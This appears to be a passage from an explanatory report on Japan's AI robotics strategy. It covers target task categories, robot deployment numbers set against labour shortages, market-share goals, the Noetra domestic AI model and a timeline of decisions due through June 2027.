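Officials have chosen eight kinds of task to start with: indoor inspection; outdoor inspection; indoor carrying; outdoor carrying; cleaning; loading and unloading goods; handling objects; and welding, painting and similar work. The Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the robot policies lists them alongside 18 fields that will each get a target number of robots. An earlier draft covered 16 fields, according to Dawn's *Japan to set up global hubs for AI robotics research*. Li Jia reports in *本土模型+千万机器人！日本祭出"主权AI"大计，2.3万亿美元押未来* ("Domestic Model plus Ten Million Robots") that medicine was among the later additions.

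In the Cabinet Secretariat's slides on robot adoption, officials expect to introduce robots for work that needs skilful fingers later, from about 2030, because such work is still too difficult and expensive to automate. So the first robots in a care home could take laundry to the right floor or patrol the corridors at night, but they couldn't help a resident put on a cardigan.

If each of the 350,000 robots did half of one person's work, they would replace the work of 175,000 people. The working-age population outside Tokyo has been shrinking by that many about every four months. Meeting the 2030 target would therefore do little to ease the national labour shortage, though it could matter a great deal to individual warehouses. On the same assumption, ten million robots would do the work of 5 million people, which would make Takaichi's promise about jobs much harder to keep.

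Japan's robot plans of 2015 and 2019 give good reason for caution about either number. The ministries admit in the AI Robotics Strategy that robots did not spread as far as they had hoped. The plans produced trials and some successful examples, but Japan had too few specialist companies to fit robots into each workplace and keep them running, and too little demand for manufacturers to produce in quantity. The new strategy addresses both problems, but specialists take years to train and the deadline is four years away.

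Japan has about 70% of the market for industrial robots, mainly for making cars and semiconductors, according to the strategy. Li, citing the International Federation of Robotics, puts its share of all industrial robot production at about half. Japan has only a little over 10% of the market for service robots, which work in places such as shops and care homes. That market is already more than three times as large as the one for industrial robots.

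The government wants Japan to have more than 30% of the market for multi-purpose robots in 2040, a share worth 20 trillion yen. The forecast of a 60 trillion yen market comes from a private survey. Applying Japan's present shares to the two existing markets gives sales of less than 1 trillion yen a year, so sales would have to grow more than twentyfold while American and Chinese companies also try to expand.

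### Third place in AI

The government has a broader aim of making Japan a leading AI nation after the United States and China, Jiji Press reports in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). It intends to include this aim in its three main national security documents, which it is due to revise by the end of 2026. The outline that officials showed the Liberal Democratic Party on 25 November also includes the goals of relying less on other countries for AI and developing technology that those countries can't do without, so that they would hesitate to cut Japan off.

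Jiji does not mention how third place would be measured. Japan could rank third in robots but much lower in the use of AI, where Microsoft ranked it 48th. The ambition for robots does at least have a figure, a market share of more than 30%.

The action plan partly conflicts with the goal of reducing dependence on foreign companies. Many of the best AI models are American, and a care home that has to save time by next year will reasonably choose a service that works well now. The faster ministries persuade businesses to adopt AI, the more businesses may rely on foreign companies before a Japanese alternative is ready.

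The government's main answer is a Japanese model that handles text, images, video and sensor data, so that a robot can understand its surroundings. Noetra, whose main shareholders are SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda, is developing it. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) puts the reported investment at around $6 billion. Li explains that the maximum is 1 trillion yen over five years and that the government will check the project's progress each year before releasing more. Those checks protect taxpayers but make the support less predictable, which is what the robot companies complained about.

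One argument for a domestic model is that factories may be unwilling to send records of their production methods abroad. A car-parts maker might let a robot learn from its best workers if the data stayed in Japan under strict controls. The model could then have training data that American developers can't get. It would still have to be reliable, because a hospital can't use a robot that drops one cup in twenty.

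A model is also only one of Akio Yamaguchi's five layers of AI. The table applies the five layers to a care-home robot and pairs each layer with a government measure.

| Layer | What the robot needs | Government measure |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Software that plans its rounds | Support for vertical AI |
| Models | A model that recognises a resident who has fallen | Up to 1 trillion yen for a domestic model |
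| Data | Records of robots working in care homes | Realistic test sites where robots collect data |
| Computing power | Chips to train the model and run the robot | Support for semiconductor factories |
| Data centres and power | Electricity for the computers that train the model | Quick measures on power infrastructure |

Japan could make one layer itself and still depend on other countries for the next. If Noetra trains its model on American chips, an American export ban could stop it from training the next version. Making everything in Japan would be extremely expensive, and the country would still have to import much of the fuel for its power stations.

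Yamaguchi's suggestion to use several suppliers and cooperate with friendly countries is more practical. If a care company can switch its robots to another AI model within a month, it can cope with a sudden price rise even if both models are foreign. Common standards for connecting robots, models and data would make switching easier and would cost much less than a chip factory. The AI Robotics Strategy includes work on these standards, mainly to make robots cheaper.

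### What is due by June 2027

The reform council's work on its unresolved questions should inform government decisions around June 2027, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports. Ministers will decide much of the funding before then. They are due to adopt the execution plan in December, three months before officials choose ways to measure AX and finish their study of AI's effect on jobs. Because support is promised over several years, a mistake in the first budget could take a long time to correct.

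The special account also needs a law, so its bonds depend on parliament as well as on the stock market.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Cabinet adoption of the execution plan; the draft budget for fiscal 2027, with details of the special account; the final reform principles; the revised national security documents |
| January 2027 | New session of parliament, which will consider the budget |
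| March 2027 | Policy for reviewing more than 16,000 rules; updated AI business guidelines; new measures of AX; end of the Gennai trial and of the study on jobs |
| April 2027 | Start of fiscal 2027, the first year of the execution plan |
| Around May 2027 | Recommendations from the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council |
| Around June 2027 | Third AI Basic Plan; results of the study on contracts and liability; trial version of a Japanese AI model for robots, free for anyone to use and adapt |
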